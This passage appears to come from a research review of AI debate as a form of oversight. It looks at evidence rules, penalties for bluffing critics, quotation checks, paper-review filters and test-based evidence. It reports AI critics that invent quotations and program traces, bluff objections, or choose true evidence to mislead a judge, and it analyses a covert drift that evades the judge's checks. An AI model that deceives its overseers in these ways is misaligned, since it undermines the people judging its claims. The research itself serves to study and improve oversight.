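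As a further check, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. Its verdicts matched between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of answers it marked correct ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 to 99% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the F1 scores they report are almost exactly what they would be if only objections were counted. The agreement rates therefore seem to measure precision, the share of objections that are correct, and a critic that objected only to glaring errors could score just as well.

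Contradictions between surviving answers are a better indication of missed faults, since at least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% or higher for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This method cannot detect cases where both models make the same error, so the proportion of surviving answers that are wrong could be higher.

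### When bluffing stops paying

The penalty needed to deter a bluff follows from a short calculation. Suppose a concession is worth 0, a successful objection is worth 1, and an objection that fails the check costs the critic L. The checker catches a bluff with probability d. If it misses the bluff, the judge falls for it with probability b. The expected reward for bluffing is then

(1 − d)b − dL,

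so bluffing does worse than conceding when

L > (1 − d)b / d.

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. If b is 0.4 and the checker catches half of all bluffs, any penalty above 0.4 is enough. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3.6, more than three times the reward for winning.

L is 0 in Marro and colleagues' scoring, because the proposer wins whether the critic accepts the answer or makes an objection that fails. A critic trained on this score would gain from any bluff that had some chance of success.

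A high penalty would solve this if checkers never rejected true objections. Let e be the share of true objections that the checker wrongly rejects, and h the chance that a true objection wins once it has passed. An honest objection is worth

(1 − e)h − eL.

With e = 0.2 and h = 0.9, the penalty of 3.6 makes this 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. An honest critic that has found a real fault then gains exactly nothing by reporting it. To discourage bluffs and still reward true objections, the penalty has to satisfy

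(1 − d)b / d < L < (1 − e)h / e.

If the checker catches one bluff in ten, the lower and upper limits on the penalty are both 3.6, so no penalty works. If it catches half, any penalty between 0.4 and 3.6 works.

The choice within that range still matters, because a critic is often unsure whether its objection is true. If it assigns probability p to the objection being true, it should raise the objection only when p times the value of a true objection exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from a false one. The table shows the minimum p this requires when b = 0.4, d = 0.5, e = 0.2 and h = 0.9.

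| Penalty L | Value of a false objection | Value of a true objection | Confidence needed to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.72 | None |
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.64 | Any above zero |
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.52 | 37% |
| 2 | −0.80 | +0.32 | 71% |
| 3 | −1.30 | +0.12 | 92% |
| 3.6 | −1.60 | 0 | Objecting never pays |

With a penalty of 3, a critic that is 85% sure it has found a fault does better to concede. Most of these concessions would miss a real fault. A designer who thinks, like Elasky and colleagues, that approving wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones should therefore choose a penalty near the bottom of the range and accept some bad objections.

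Improving the checker helps more than raising the penalty. If the checker caught 95% of bluffs and wrongly rejected only 2% of true objections, any penalty between about 0.02 and 44 would work. Reaching that accuracy requires evidence that distinguishes true objections from false ones, because a checker told only to demand more proof would reject more of both.

Large penalties that rarely apply are also hard to learn from. If the checker catches one bluff in ten, it has a 43% chance of catching none in a group of eight bluffs. The training algorithm then receives only the rewards for successful bluffs from that group.

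### Filtering objections to scientific papers

Systems that review scientific papers offer a test of this trade-off on real text, since they raise many objections and their designers have tried several ways of filtering them. EquiReview-R and DIAGPaper keep a criticism in the review only if it passes a check. FactReview instead applies an adjustable check to the support for a paper's claims, so an endorsement has to pass. A stricter check on objections should reduce false objections but may miss faults, while a stricter check on support should let fewer faults through but withhold approval from some sound claims.

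*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EquiReview-R, which starts with a list of concerns from an earlier reviewing system, E3. For each concern, EquiReview-R records the alleged failure, where it occurs in the reviewed paper, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle it. It then gives the concern one of seven outcomes: supported, narrowed, refuted, merged with another, resolved, unresolved with high consequence, or unresolved with lower consequence.

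EquiReview-R keeps supported and narrowed concerns in the review and removes refuted, merged and resolved ones. It must also keep unresolved concerns that could undermine a main result, so serious concerns need less proof to stay than minor ones. For example, if a reviewer alleges that a paper's authors used test data to choose their model, EquiReview-R looks for the passage on model selection and checks whether they consulted the test labels. Depending on what it finds, it keeps the allegation, reduces it to a complaint about unclear reporting, or removes it.

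Zhang and colleagues compared EquiReview-R with a version of E3 that used about the same amount of computation to generate more criticism. One test used pairs of nearly identical papers, one with a planted fault and one without. Another used 271 papers new to both systems.

| Measure | E3 with equal computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Clean papers with a false concern | 10.8% | 3.3% |
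| Unseen papers with a major unjustified objection | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Unseen papers with a major problem missed or left open | 13.7% | 12.5% |

EquiReview-R lost 0.9 percentage points of recall on planted faults but cut false concerns by more than two thirds. When Zhang and colleagues removed the evidence-guided revision, the share of unseen papers with a major unjustified objection rose from 8.1% to 14.2%, so most of the improvement came from checking the objections.

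EquiReview-R can prune its list and still miss few faults because it then searches the paper twice for further problems, once without seeing the current review and once with it. Removing either search raised the share of papers with a major omission to about 17%. A debate that filters the critic's objections and then ends would have nothing to make up for the true objections it loses.

All the labels for the 271 papers came from models in one family, GPT-5.6, so the models may share mistakes. The two main judges agreed reasonably well about whether a concern was valid (0.74) but much less about whether it was important (0.52), and 30.3% of the items needed a third opinion. Evidence can confirm that a paper lacks a certain experiment without settling whether the paper needed it.

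### Letting the author answer back

DIAGPaper (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) has no separate checker. One set of models proposes weaknesses, each with a category and a location in the paper under review, and another model plays the author and contests them one by one. The simulated author rates each weakness as fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and the evidence for it as substantial, moderate or weak. The two sides argue for at most three rounds, and then the system drops any weakness with a combined score below 0.4.

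On average, 40.4% of the weaknesses were kept. For a paper about language models for antibodies, 14 of the 36 initial weaknesses remained. One of those dropped was that the researchers had not tried other training objectives. The simulated author pointed to the paper's experiments and its justification for its choice, and argued that testing fewer than all the alternatives is not a design flaw. The complaint's final score was 0.32.

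Zou and colleagues tested whether this filter removes the right objections by comparing the output with human reviewers' criticisms that senior conference reviewers had marked as valid. Removing the rebuttal lowered the F1 score for this match from 50.23 to 45.19, a larger change than removing any other component caused. The researchers do not report precision and recall separately for the version without a rebuttal, so the number of good objections the filter removes is unknown. The score also gives no credit for real weaknesses that the human reviewers overlooked.

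Among the invalid weaknesses that remained, 71.4% were factually plausible but made unreasonable demands, such as large additional experiments or discussion of topics outside the paper's scope. An author can easily refute a false statement about the paper by pointing to the text, but an excessive demand may rest on a true statement. For example, a critic can cite accurate evidence that a paper tests only three datasets, even if three are enough.

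This suggests that an evidence rule needs a standard of importance as well as a standard of proof. Zhang and colleagues count a concern as major only if resolving it could change a principal claim, the interpretation of a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation. Debates about questions with a single correct answer can use a simpler test, which is whether the alleged fault changes the answer.

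### Requiring evidence for approval

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter requirement for support. The system extracts a paper's claims and checks them against other literature and the paper's own derivations, code and experimental design, running the code where possible. It labels each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified. Flawed requires a demonstrated error, and Questioned requires a specific doubt backed by evidence. A claim without enough evidence either way is Unverified.

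The gate determines how much evidence a claim needs to count as Supported. If m checks apply to a claim and n of them find sufficient support, the levels are:

- Lenient: n ≥ 1
- Moderate: n ≥ 2m/3, rounded up to a whole number
- Strict: n = m

With four checks, support requires passing one at the lenient level, three at the moderate level and all four at the strict level. An unresolved contradiction blocks support at every level.

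On 300 papers, the lenient gate accepted 84.7% of the claims that annotators considered supported and 10.4% of those they considered flawed or questionable. The moderate gate reduced these figures to 77.6% and 6.8%, and a strict gate lowers both further.

The percentages don't show that the papers contained more claims of the first kind (4,033) than of the second (3,050). Moving from lenient to moderate withheld support from about 286 sound claims and about 110 problematic ones, or roughly 2.6 sound claims for every problematic one. That may be worthwhile in peer review, where a sound claim is only marked Unverified and a person can look at it again. In a debate that treats every unsupported answer as wrong, the same requirement would penalise many correct answers.

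Yue and colleagues also tested having a language model apply the rules. Normally, a language model assesses whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then assigns the status. When a language model assigned the status instead, using the same evidence, the same assessments and the complete rules, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, which is worse than the program's result at the lenient setting. Detection of flawed or questionable claims fell from 76.4% to 71.3%. A rule given to a model only as an instruction can therefore be much less strict in practice than its wording suggests.

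Some forms of evidence are also too hard to obtain to require. Of the 28 papers in the sample with code, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, even after repairs, and only 8 had a run that matched a claim closely enough to count as evidence, which meant using the same data, metric and model. If critics or authors had to produce such a run, most of these papers would yield no admissible evidence.

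### When the check tests the paperwork

A strict rule can also reject a conclusion that has all the evidence it needs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, using a system in which the judge, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, read passages and gave a verdict on a claim. A program accepted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model had also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the evidence also had to cover what the claim asserted. If a verdict failed these checks, the program changed it to "not enough information".

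In the easier of two conditions, where almost any search found the right passages, the system wrongly reported insufficient evidence for 34 claims. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them, but it declined to decide 15, and the program overturned its verdicts on the other 18. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, the rules reduced accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence that contradicted this, marked it as refuting the claim and explained why, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch, but its only remedy was to declare the evidence insufficient, so the final answer was still wrong. Sending the verdict back for correction might have fixed the answer. A critic that has found a real fault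 but filled in a form incorrectly could also be allowed to correct it, provided its designer limits the number of attempts.

### Training with a checker

No published training run appears to compare the same debate with and without an evidence rule. Kenton and colleagues varied the critic's instructions, the judge and the word limit, while Elasky and colleagues did not study the value of debate in training. The effect of a rule on a critic that is learning to win is therefore an inference from the calculation above and from similar systems.

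*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025) describes a training method in which a generator writes a text or a program and a critic names one likely fault in it, such as a false statement or an input that the program mishandles. An external validator then checks the allegation. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Because there is no judge to persuade, an invented fault earns the critic nothing, however convincing it sounds.

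In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write short biographies, and the validator checked disputed facts against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 61.9% to 81.7%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share ended at 60.7%, slightly below that of the untrained model. The gain therefore depended on informative verdicts. Beating random verdicts is a weaker result than beating an ordinary judge would be, because even a gullible judge's verdicts contain some information.

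Wu and colleagues also tested a critic that did not learn. With this critic, the share of correct facts reached 82.5%, partly because the generator learned to write fewer facts. In programming, the share of its test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the generator adapted to its patterns. The critic that learned stayed above 39%, so it kept finding real faults under training pressure, at least when only real faults were rewarded.

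Results are less consistent without an outside source to settle the dispute. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes an adaptation of RLAC that learns without ground-truth labels. This adaptation raised a model's score for following users' stated preferences from 44.7 to 55.3, but slightly lowered its score for recognising humour, from 63.1 to 62.0.

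RLAC also doesn't let the critic concede, which is the choice that matters most for false objections. The critic has to name a fault in every text, even a perfect one, and earns 0 if the fault is not real. Its training therefore does not show whether a penalty would teach a critic to stay silent about correct answers and still object to wrong ones.

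## Quotations as evidence

When a debate is about a document, the simplest evidence is a passage copied from it. A program can compare the copy with the original using almost no computation, and this check would have exposed the quotations that Kenton and colleagues' trained critic invented. Most of what researchers know about quotations as evidence comes from experiments in which the debaters can read a short story and the judge cannot, so the judge depends on what the debaters choose to quote.

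### From quotation to verdict

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave their debaters a quotation tool that works in four steps:

1. The debater puts tags around the words it attributes to the story.
2. A program searches the story for exactly those words.
3. If the program finds them, it labels the quotation verified. Otherwise, it labels it unverified.
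4. The judge, who has instructions to trust only verified quotations, reads the labelled arguments and chooses between two answers.

The tool does not delete unverified quotations or penalise the debater, so it protects only a judge who pays attention to the labels. The model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations as genuine, despite their instructions.

A quotation may be unverified because the debater invented it or because a small copying error broke the exact match. To estimate how many were invented, Khan and colleagues counted the quotations of more than seven words that had no overlap with the story's wording. Debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these quotations and were more persuasive than debaters built on Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

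Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed by comparing versions in which the debaters could only argue, only quote, or do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one. No version allowed quotations without the labels, so the test shows the value of the two together, and the value of the string match by itself remains unknown.

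### The hidden-story experiments

The stories come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them science fiction. The questions are hard to answer from skimming the text. Experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign a debater to each.

The first experiments let the judge see the story briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers defended each answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three supporting passages. The judges, who were crowd workers, then had 90 seconds with the story. Some also got the selected passages, and some got both the passages and the arguments, but the arguments did not help them answer the questions.

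The lack of rebuttal might have explained the earlier result, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges now had up to five minutes for each decision. They did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

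Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Their debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation, which the interface highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. If the judge gave the right answer a final probability of p after continuing the debate t times, the judge's score was

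log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Judges were penalized for prolonging a debate, which stopped them from having the debaters quote the whole story. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, not a detectable difference. GPT-4 used evidence poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

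A few months later, Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with model debaters. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, was 48% accurate without help, 76% after a debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Debate |
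|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Passages without arguments: 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Passages without arguments: 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | Consultancy: 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | Consultancy: 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judge | None | Consultancy: 54% | 76% |

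In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate. They first had it imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then trained it to prefer speeches that would leave the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during debate training, but they found no such improvement when they trained consultants.

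These results are encouraging about judges, but they provide little evidence about manufactured objections, because one debater always had to attack the right answer and could gain nothing by conceding. None of the experiments measured how often a critic free to agree would object to a correct answer, or whether the quotation check would make it object less often.

### Finding evidence and evaluating it

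Debate helped judges only when they could not read the story. One explanation is that debaters both find the relevant passages and help the judge work out what they show, and judges who can search the story themselves need less help finding passages.

The single-turn experiment largely separates the effect of the quoted passages from that of the arguments. Giving workers the selected passages raised their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The passages saved the workers some searching, but the arguments did not help them interpret the passages. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

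Michael and colleagues suggest that those judges could learn more by skimming the story than by reading short arguments. They also note that their own debates were longer and let the judge ask questions, so hiding the story may not account for the whole difference.

Experiments in which the judge cannot read the story suggest that finding evidence matters more than rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither debater has seen the other's case. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's benefit came from showing the judge evidence selected by both sides. Rebuttal added comparatively little. Similarly, 81% of the human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

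It matters who selects the evidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for the debaters. Judges were still less accurate with consultants, because a single advocate for the wrong answer could leave out the passages that would refute it.

Samuel Bowman, who worked on several of these experiments, pointed out in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that if a debate is long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments. Under Michael and colleagues' limits, two debaters could together reveal 500 characters per round, so quoting an average story of 27,700 characters would take about 55 rounds. Their debates averaged 2.7 rounds.

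The experiments are therefore a good model of a supervisor who has too much to read, such as someone checking a claim about thousands of company emails, but they model less well a supervisor who has the whole document and cannot understand it. A debate about a proof that the judge can see in full tests that problem more directly.

### Existence, context and support

A judge who receives a quotation needs to know whether the words appear in the source, whether the debater interprets them correctly in context, and whether they support the objection. String matching establishes only that the words appear in the source.

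A story in the two-turn experiment shows how much this leaves open. An alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the captives unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters pursuing the captives.

The writer defending the bounty hunters quoted the phrase "like rabbits in a snare". The writer defending the right answer quoted the ship's assurance, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you". Both quotations are genuine, so a string match would verify both.

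A judge who sees only the words about rabbits does not know who is speaking or what the comparison describes. A few more lines of the story might supply that context. But even if they confirm the writer's reading, that the ship was a trap, the quotation does not favour bounty hunters over curious aliens, because either could set a trap. The ship's assurance is better evidence because it concerns what the masters want, which is where the two answers differ. However, the ship is the captor and might be lying, so the judge still has to decide whether to believe it.

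Writers on both sides also quoted the line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer took this as a plain statement of the ship's purpose. The other argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. Here the writers agreed on the line's wording and context, and disagreed only about what it supports.

The strongest point against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writers defending the right answer said so, but no quotation can prove that something is absent. A program could search the story for the phrase "bounty hunter", which is a different check from matching a quotation, but it would miss bounty hunters described in other words.

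Debaters trained to win also used genuine quotations that had little to do with their claims. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' transcripts, the question is why a family is travelling together. The debater defending the answer "to make money" quoted the grandfather's complaint that the "'23 models" of their vehicle "never were any good". The quotation passed the check, and the debater argued that dissatisfaction with a purchase showed a commercial motive.

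Better interfaces can help judges see quotations in context. In the single-turn experiment, clicking on a passage opened the story at that place. Michael and colleagues displayed all the quotations in story order, which helped judges see how they fitted together. A program could also automatically show the paragraph surrounding each quotation. This would reveal when a quotation cuts a sentence off before a "not", but it would not help when the missing context is twenty pages away.

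### Misleading with true evidence

A set of true statements can support a false conclusion if someone chooses them for that purpose. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define this in two parts. Each piece of evidence satisfies local truth if it agrees with the facts. The evidence E as a whole is a global lie if it makes a false hypothesis more probable to the reader than the true one:

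P(H_false | E) > P(H_true | E).

One study tested whether real social-media posts about news events could mislead models. Some models used true posts to write a narrative that suggested a false account without stating anything false, then cut it into short posts and put these in a suggestive order. The tested models read these posts and drew their own conclusions. On average, the proprietary models adopted the false account in 74.4% of cases and the open-weight models in 70.6%. Judges relying on these models' reports accepted the false account more than 60% of the time.

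Individual models varied widely around the average, from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest of the proprietary models. More importantly for debate, nobody argued for the true account, so the experiment does not show how well a reader would do with an opponent to point out what is missing. It does show that checking each piece of evidence separately does not protect a reader.

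*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) cites this work and raises a different problem. A debater may deserve to win, and win with true evidence, while choosing that evidence to influence the judge on another matter. In the paper's example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that subtly suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause that the debate never tested.

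The analysis is mathematical and uses an existing debate protocol in which the debaters argue about a long computation. In each round, the proposer reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If the critic challenges the report, the judge estimates the probability from samples. The proposer loses if its report differs from the estimate by at least 1/(4d), where d is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors.

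Suppose the proposer wants to reveal a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. It makes an honest estimate and adds ΔQ, where Δ is a small constant. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the proposer's chance of winning barely changes against an honest critic. But the small shifts add up over T rounds, and the information they reveal about Q grows at least in proportion to

h · min(1, Δ²T),

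where h is the initial uncertainty about Q. Each report is accurate enough to survive a challenge, but the transcript as a whole can give the fact away.

The leak is slow when the shifts are this small. With d = 150, Δ must be below 1/2400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. That many rounds might be realistic for the formal protocol, where every step of a computation gets a round, but not for a debate of a few speeches. Choosing between quotations gives a debater much more freedom in each turn than slightly shifting a probability does, though the theorems do not cover the choice of quotations.

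The proposed remedy lets the critic challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad report. The judge compares the last N reports with its own estimates and averages the signed differences. The challenge succeeds if the size of the average is at least 1/(4d√N). Under the theorem's conditions, an honest proposer with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer that shifts its reports by 1/(d√N) or more wins less than 1% of the time.

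Catching smaller shifts requires more work from the judge. By this formula, the judge needs a window of 256 rounds to catch a shift of 1/(16d), and 1,024 rounds to catch one half that size. The debaters' work per round stays the same. A proposer could alternate the direction of its shifts so that they average to zero, and Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

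A comparable remedy for quotations would be to review the passages a critic selects across many debates. This might reveal that its quotations repeatedly draw attention to the same side issue, a pattern no single debate would show.

### Borrowing rules from competitive debate

Human debaters also misuse quotations, and their leagues have rules against it. In American policy debate, two teams argue over a proposed policy and read out excerpts, known as cards, from published sources. The NCFCA, an American debate league, forbids debaters to change "might" to "will" in a quotation, present a summary as a quotation or invent a source (NCFCA, 2024). Opponents and judges may ask to see the evidence.

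A string match can enforce the ban on altered words more reliably than a tired judge. The right to see the evidence also lets an opponent look for missing context. Debaters still misrepresent what they have read, even with such rules. The 3NR's *How to Never Clip Cards* (2014) is a guide to avoiding "clipping", which means skipping part of a card while presenting it as read in full. It describes clipping as widespread and attributes it partly to unclear speaking habits that judges had tolerated.

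*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026 by a former high-school debater, proposes adapting the structure of policy debate for AI models. Each speaker first gives a constructive speech, which may introduce new arguments, and later a rebuttal, which may only continue existing ones. After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker and can expose errors, deception and bad citations. The side defending the proposition speaks both first and last.

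The proposal mainly addresses critics that save their strongest objection for the final turn. It would also stop a critic from introducing a misleading quotation when nobody can answer it. But a rule covering all new quotations would prevent the proposer from quoting the missing context in a rebuttal, so it would need an exception for direct replies.

Current models can handle the format. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system that can win full policy debates. Winning shows that the system is persuasive, but not that the format leads judges to the truth.

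Researchers who had competed as debaters were sceptical. David Africa replied that human formats reveal more about how debate fails than about how to fix it, because contestants learn to use whatever judges reward, including buzzwords and very fast speech. Ethan Elasky, who led the 2026 study of weak judges, added that contestants in the most competitive formats often do not debate the announced question. He also objected that requiring a complete case at the start would limit debate to arguments short enough to write out. The theoretical protocols are meant for much larger arguments, where debaters explore only the disputed parts.

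These objections are good reasons not to copy the whole format, especially since the post offers no experiments, but they are weaker reasons not to test individual rules. Elasky suggested a version for debates in ordinary prose, in which every argument must appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. A short cross-examination about the source of each quotation would also be easy to test.

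*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* points out that courts are another place to look for rules, because their disputes also have high stakes. American federal courts have a rule to counter selective quotation. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the introduction of any other part that in fairness should be considered at the same time. In an AI debate, this rule would let the proposer attach the missing passage to the critic's quotation, so the judge would not first read the misleading version alone.

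### Can the opponent supply the missing context?

The usual defence of debate against selective quotation is that the opponent has read the same source and can quote the rest. The hidden-story experiments by Michael and colleagues give this some support. Judges were wrong in 26% of human consultancies, and in about half of these (roughly 14% of all consultancies) they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The comparable failure in debates, where the honest debater does not present important evidence, contributed to 46% of the errors, or about 7% of all debates.

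Khan and colleagues' results with human judges are similar. Judges could not extract key evidence in about 16% of consultancies, while the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of debates. The categories do not match exactly, but in both experiments, adding an opponent seems to have roughly halved the rate of evidence failures.

The most common cause of error in debates is still that the honest debater's quotations fail to establish the right answer. Khan and colleagues often found that the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the honest debater had not used it. Their debaters date from 2023, and current models may well search a story better. Better searching would not solve every case, however, because in 26% of the debates that ended in error, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

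The defence also requires a chance to reply, which the proposer lacks when the critic has the last word. Judges can cause the same problem by ending the debate too soon. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

An opponent also has no reason to correct a misleading impression that does not affect the verdict. In the bridge example, a debater who claims the bridge is safe gains nothing by proving the maintenance was good, unless this also makes the bridge look safer. If both debaters would benefit from the same false impression, neither has a reason to supply the context that would remove it.

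## Tests, counterexamples and proofs as evidence

A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the critic's point. Critics can offer stronger evidence when a computer can run or check the disputed answer, as with a program, a statistical model or a formal proof. This evidence takes one of four main forms.

| The critic submits | The checker's task | A pass establishes | Still open |
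|---|---|---|---|
| An input on which a program fails, with the expected output | Run the program and compare the outputs | The program does not produce the expected output | Whether the input is allowed and the expected output is right |
| A statistic on which a model departs from its data | Compute it on the real data and on data simulated from the model | Chance would rarely produce so large a gap | Whether the gap matters |
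| A corrected answer | Test the correction | The correction passes the test | Whether the original was wrong, and for the reason given |
| A formal proof that a claim is false | Check every step with a proof assistant, a program that accepts only valid steps | The formal claim is false | Whether the formal claim means the same as the original one |

The program in the grid puzzle prints 4 when n is 0. If the puzzle's constraints had said that n is at least 1, the same run would not be evidence of a bug, because a correct program may do anything on inputs it will never receive. Running the code would still show what the program does, which critics often get wrong. Fabricated traces of a program's behaviour accounted for 65–85% of the cases in which Elasky and colleagues' critics rejected a correct program.

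### Criticisms of statistical models

A statistical model predicts a spread of outcomes, so a critic usually cannot refute it with a single wrong output. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote each criticism as a short Python function that computes a number from a dataset. For example, a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. To test whether the real counts vary more than this, a critic can submit a function that divides their variance by their mean.

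The checker simulates m datasets from the model and applies the function T to each of them and to the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that score at least as high as the real one:

p = (number of simulated datasets with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)) / m.

A small p-value means that the model rarely produces data like the real data. However, if a critic submits 24 independent functions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 71% of the time. CriticAL corrects for this by dividing the threshold by the number of functions, so each of the 24 needs a p-value below about 0.002. This makes it much harder to win by submitting many weak objections.

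Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with an unaided critic on invented data about radon levels in buildings. The radon level depended on the floor and the amount of uranium, and the dataset also contained two irrelevant columns, for county and soil. The model under review left out the floor. Each critic produced twenty criticisms, and five of CriticAL's passed the test. Four of these correctly identified the floor as the missing variable, and the fifth noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong but didn't identify the cause.

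Unlike CriticAL, the unaided critic had access to the data and the statistical model's predictions, but it mostly gave generic advice to expand the model. When another language model revised the statistical model based on this advice, it often added every available column, including irrelevant ones.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave CriticAL some models that matched their data and some that did not. The share of matching models that CriticAL objected to closely followed the chosen threshold. A designer can therefore set the false objection rate in advance, which few evidence rules allow. The experiment did not include the unaided critic, so the direct comparison rests on the radon example and on ratings by people and language models, who strongly preferred CriticAL's critiques.

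The method only works for answers that can generate data to compare with reality. It also doesn't show whether a discrepancy is important, because with enough data even a harmless simplification will fail a statistical test.

### Corrections that have to work

A critic can also show that it has understood a fault by fixing it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used this idea to select training data for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model:

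1. The model reads a mathematics or science problem, a solution to be criticised, and a different solution known to be correct.
2. It examines the first solution step by step, names the first error, if any, and writes a corrected solution.
3. The same model then checks the corrected solution without seeing the reference. The critique is kept only if the model finds no error in the correction.

The reference solution was included because the model tended to approve wrong solutions without it. The check in the third step was meant to remove critiques that approved every step of a solution but then rejected its final answer. Of 665,000 solutions, 51.4% yielded a critique that passed.

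Tang and colleagues trained the model on a balanced selection of these critiques, without the reference solutions. After training, it could correct 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. On tests that also required it to find the first faulty step, its average F1 score rose from 37.8 to 45.0. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the reference solutions, so they do not measure the value of the check alone.

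The check covers only the correction, which leaves an important gap. If a critic falsely objects to a correct solution and then writes another correct one, the correction passes. It also passes if the critic blames the wrong step of a faulty solution but still solves the problem. In a debate, the checker would at least have to confirm that the original answer fails the test that the correction passes.

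This kind of evidence is also hard to produce, because the critic has to be able to solve the problem. The pass rate was 91.8% on school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, but only 27.1% on olympiad problems. Some of that drop may be due to the model's mistakes as a checker. But a critic that can see an error in an olympiad proof without knowing how to repair it would have no evidence of this kind to submit.

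*CIVER* (2026) takes a related approach to code review, testing a reviewer's finding by editing the program. A real finding should change after a repair aimed at it, but not after an unrelated edit. This ties the correction more closely to the alleged fault than checking the finished answer does.

### A contest that paid for crashes

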